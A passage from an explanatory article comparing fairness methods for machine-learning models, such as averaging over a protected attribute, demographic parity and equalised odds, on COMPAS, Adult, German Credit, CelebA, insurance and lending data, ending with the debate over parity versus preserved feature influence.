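| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | Sex | Age, number of dependents | 30 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | Being a husband, having a spouse in the armed forces | 10 |

On all three datasets, the protected attribute had no SHAP influence in the averaged model, and the two correlated features had about the same influence as in the full model. Most of the other methods reached a lower demographic disparity, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one correlated feature, and their accuracy was significantly lower. The reductions methods on COMPAS were the main example.

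To make the racial bias in COMPAS clearer, the researchers removed 500 records of Black defendants who did not reoffend. If they picked those records at random, the removal multiplied the odds of reoffending by the same factor for every Black defendant, whatever their age or record. This adds a constant to the log-odds, which a logistic regression can absorb in its coefficient for race. The experiment therefore used a kind of bias that the averaged model handles well. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the test data presumably came from the same altered records, so a model that had learned the added bias would score as more accurate.

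On the Adult dataset, demographic parity must reduce accuracy on the recorded labels. Even a model that predicted every income correctly would have a disparity of about 0.20. To remove it, the model would have to wrongly predict high incomes for another 20% of the women, who make up about a third of the dataset, so about 7% of all its predictions would be wrong. Averaging has no such minimum loss of accuracy, because it would leave the disparity in place if sex had no effect on income once the other features were known.

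### Tests against clean labels

In their 2023 simulations, Grabowicz and colleagues measured resilience directly. They generated clean decisions with log-odds of x1 and tainted ones with log-odds of x1 + 5z. This bias is extreme, since adding 5 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 99%. They varied the correlation between x1 and z and averaged the results over 100 random datasets for each value. This time the averaged model was the optimal mixture, whose weights minimise error on the training data.

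With clean training labels, only three methods avoided biasing the model: ordinary training, the optimal mixture, and a method based on envy-freeness (neither group would prefer the other's treatment). With tainted labels, as the correlation grew, the mixture's resilience stayed high while the blind model's fell. A method that equalises error rates by adjusting predictions separately for each group did poorly at every correlation because it uses Z in the final decision.

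In a repeat of the test on 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, the mixture's advantage over ordinary training was large for linear regression but small for logistic regression, where ordinary training came second whether or not it included Z. Noise is one likely reason. The outcomes in the logistic case are weighted coin tosses, so even a perfect model makes large errors, and the extra error from bias changes the ratio less. With neural networks and a non-linear process, the mixture was more resilient than the blind model on 80% of the datasets.

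Another simulation showed how much accuracy other methods lose when there is no discrimination to correct. It modified the hiring example with experience and hair length so that the employer had considered only experience. The scores below are relative to a perfect model, which would score 1.

| Method | Relative utility |
|---|---|
| Optimal mixture | 1.000 |
| Envy-freeness | 0.997 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.838 |
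| Equal misclassification rates | 0.777 |
| Approximate equalised odds | 0.634 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.570 |
| Equalised odds, by adjusting predictions | 0.328 |
| Limit on disparate impact | 0.179 |

When the protected attribute Z has no effect, the mixture reduces to ordinary training. An employer who is unsure whether past decisions were biased therefore risks little accuracy by using the mixture, but may lose a lot by imposing parity.

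The advantage mostly disappeared on real records. The optimal mixture performed about as well as the blind model on both German Credit and the 7,214 original COMPAS records. Perhaps the features reveal little about the protected attribute, or the attribute has little effect of its own, so fixed and implicit weights give nearly the same predictions. German Credit is also small, so a slight difference would be hard to detect.

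The mixture did better against the other methods, with the highest accuracy and the lowest demographic disparity on German Credit. On COMPAS, with race as the only protected attribute, it was among the most accurate and had a middling disparity. A method that limits disparate impact had a much lower disparity there, but its accuracy was far lower and other gaps between the groups widened.

When the researchers protected race and sex together, they compared Black men with every other group defined by race and sex. The mixture had smaller gaps in positive predictions and false positives than either ordinary training or GerryFair, a method designed to protect many subgroups at once, and its accuracy stayed high. It did slightly worse than ordinary training on one measure, the gap between groups in the share of people predicted to reoffend who did. The blind model again performed similarly to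 the mixture.

### The relabelled photographs

The most realistic test with known clean labels was to predict whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were blond. Discrimination is unlikely to have affected the original labels, so Grabowicz and colleagues could introduce the bias themselves. They selected equal numbers of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women, giving 5,548 photographs for training and 720 for testing. They then relabelled half the blond men in the training set as not blond.

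They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on these labels with the gender markings described earlier, and averaged its predictions over the two markings. They trained a second network on the same labels without any markings, and a third on clean labels.

The averaged network's cross-loss and group disparities were close to those of the network with clean labels. The network without markings did poorly, especially on blond men, because it could infer gender from the face. The method that equalises error rates had the lowest demographic disparity but the highest cross-loss, and did particularly badly on blond people of both sexes.

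Averaging over the two markings worked even though the bias lowered the predictions for blond men only, not for all men. If the marked network recognises hair colour perfectly, it gives a blond person a probability of 1 with the female marking and 0.5 with the male one. The equally weighted average is 0.75, which is above 0.5, so the network classifies every blond person correctly. Everyone else gets 0 with either marking. The network without markings gives blond men 0.5, which is no better than chance.

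Some of the lost accuracy is in the predictions for blond women, whose probability falls from 1 to 0.75. But the average squared error over all blond people halves, from 0.125 to 0.0625.

### Insurance and credit data

For insurers, whose labels are clean, removing proxy influence reduces accuracy. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) measured the loss in a simulated health portfolio of 100,000 policies, where the true expected claims were known. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions is from another. The blind price diverged from the true price that takes sex into account by 0.0063, and the averaged price by 0.0079. Averaging therefore increased the loss by 25%, but about four-fifths of the total came from leaving sex out of the pricing.

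Missing data caused little further loss of accuracy. When the insurer knew the sex of only 30% of customers, the network designed for incomplete data produced an averaged price with a divergence of 0.3 from the correct averaged price.

The loss can be calculated similarly for real portfolios. Suppose a blind price equals the true average claim for every set of permitted features. Replacing it with another price based on the same features then raises the mean squared error by the average squared difference between the two prices. Lindholm and colleagues' PD score is that difference for the nearest price free of proxying, divided by the blind price's variance. In their motor portfolio with ethnicity, PD was 0.00277, so moving to the nearest such price would lose about 0.3% of the variation in claims that the blind price explains. Using the price averaged with portfolio shares may lose slightly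 more, because that price need not be the nearest.

Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, compared several corrections using a generalised linear model and boosted decision trees. The trees were more accurate but had larger disparities. One correction did best on fairness between groups, and another on treating similar people alike. Boonen and colleagues therefore searched for combinations of models that balanced accuracy with several kinds of fairness, and found that these gave better trade-offs than any single model.

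Results for lending are less clear. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) found that fairness methods could improve both fairness and accuracy on widely used credit datasets. But on some of those datasets, ordinary classifiers do little better than guessing, so they have little accuracy to lose. On PAKDD, for example, a decision tree had a balanced accuracy of 0.524 and another standard classifier had 0.509, where guessing would give 0.5. The demographic disparity between the sexes was also small, at only 0.012 for the decision tree and 0.002 for the other classifier.

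*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) measured the cost in money. Demographic parity generally cost more than equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay. The blind model lost less than the baseline ($154,000 compared with $180,000) and had smaller gaps between groups. However, every model lost money, so a lender would have done better by refusing all applications. With the assumed interest rate of 10% and a loss of 70% on each default, a loan is worth making only if the chance of default is below 12.5%. A rule can therefore lose less money because it approves fewer people, for reasons unrelated to fairness.

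In Sharma's experiment on Californian census records, removing education from the income model lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The adjusted versions kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution, depending on the strength of the correction.

Removing some disparities may not reduce accuracy. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* examined the premiums that 34 car insurers quoted in Illinois. After controls for risk and geography, premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white ones. If those controls capture risk well, removing the difference would not make prices less accurate. But the data describe zip codes instead of individual drivers, and the protected attribute is an estimate, so the study cannot establish this for any one insurer.

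These newer studies add real prices and monetary estimates. None of them tests an averaged model on loan decisions whose fair outcome is known, so CelebA is still the closest substitute.

### Parity or preserved influence

People who favour preserving influence and people who favour parity disagree about which disparities a model should leave in place. Grabowicz and colleagues argue that the law permits some disparity when a feature serves a business necessity, so a model should keep the weight that such a feature warrants. Supporters of parity reply that these features reflect inherited inequality, and that a model that preserves their influence perpetuates it.

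Literacy tests for voters in the segregated American South seemed neutral, but minorities had been denied equal access to education. Grabowicz and colleagues use this example and propose correcting such a feature first, but a lender may lack the data to do that.

Suppose a lender knows salaries but has no measure of skill. As in the earlier example, salary is x1 = s + z, where s is skill and z is a premium for White workers. Now let skill also differ between the groups, so that s = s0 + d·z, where s0 is unrelated to race. A rate that depended only on skill would be β0 − s. The two approaches miss it by different amounts:

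- Preserving salary's influence gives β0 − x1, which has a squared error of 1 whatever the value of d.
- Comparing each applicant's salary with the average for their own group gives β0 − s0, which has a squared error of d².

Parity is therefore more accurate when d is between −1 and 1, that is, when discrimination contributes more to the pay gap than any difference in skill does. The lender's records show only the total gap, so they cannot be used to determine whether this condition holds. The disagreement is partly about facts outside the data, such as how employers set pay and how schools treated different groups.

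This form of parity also requires the lender to use each applicant's race. Lindholm and colleagues describe a similar correction for insurance, which moves each customer to the same rank in a common distribution of prices. They note that this correction is a form of direct discrimination. A lender that does not use race has to reach parity through other features, which is how hair length gained influence in the hiring example.

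In insurance, parity also means that some customers pay for others' claims. In the motor portfolio, group 1 averaged 0.365 claims a year and the other groups averaged 0.241. If every group paid the same on average, group 1 would pay 31% less than its claims cost and everybody else would pay about 4% more than theirs. Boonen and colleagues warn that such cross-subsidies can drive away low-risk customers. They also cite Irish private health insurance, where cross-subsidies are accepted and everyone on a plan pays the same premium regardless of health, although this depends on an effective scheme for sharing risks among insurers.

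Lenders can also use business necessity to argue against preserving influence. Sharma reports an argument that a lender need not adopt a less discriminatory model if it fails the lender's "business objective", which the lender itself defines. A lender that defined its objective as matching its past decisions could reject the averaged loan model and keep the blind one. If it instead tested the models on whether borrowers repaid, it could no longer count agreement with the clerk's decisions as accuracy.
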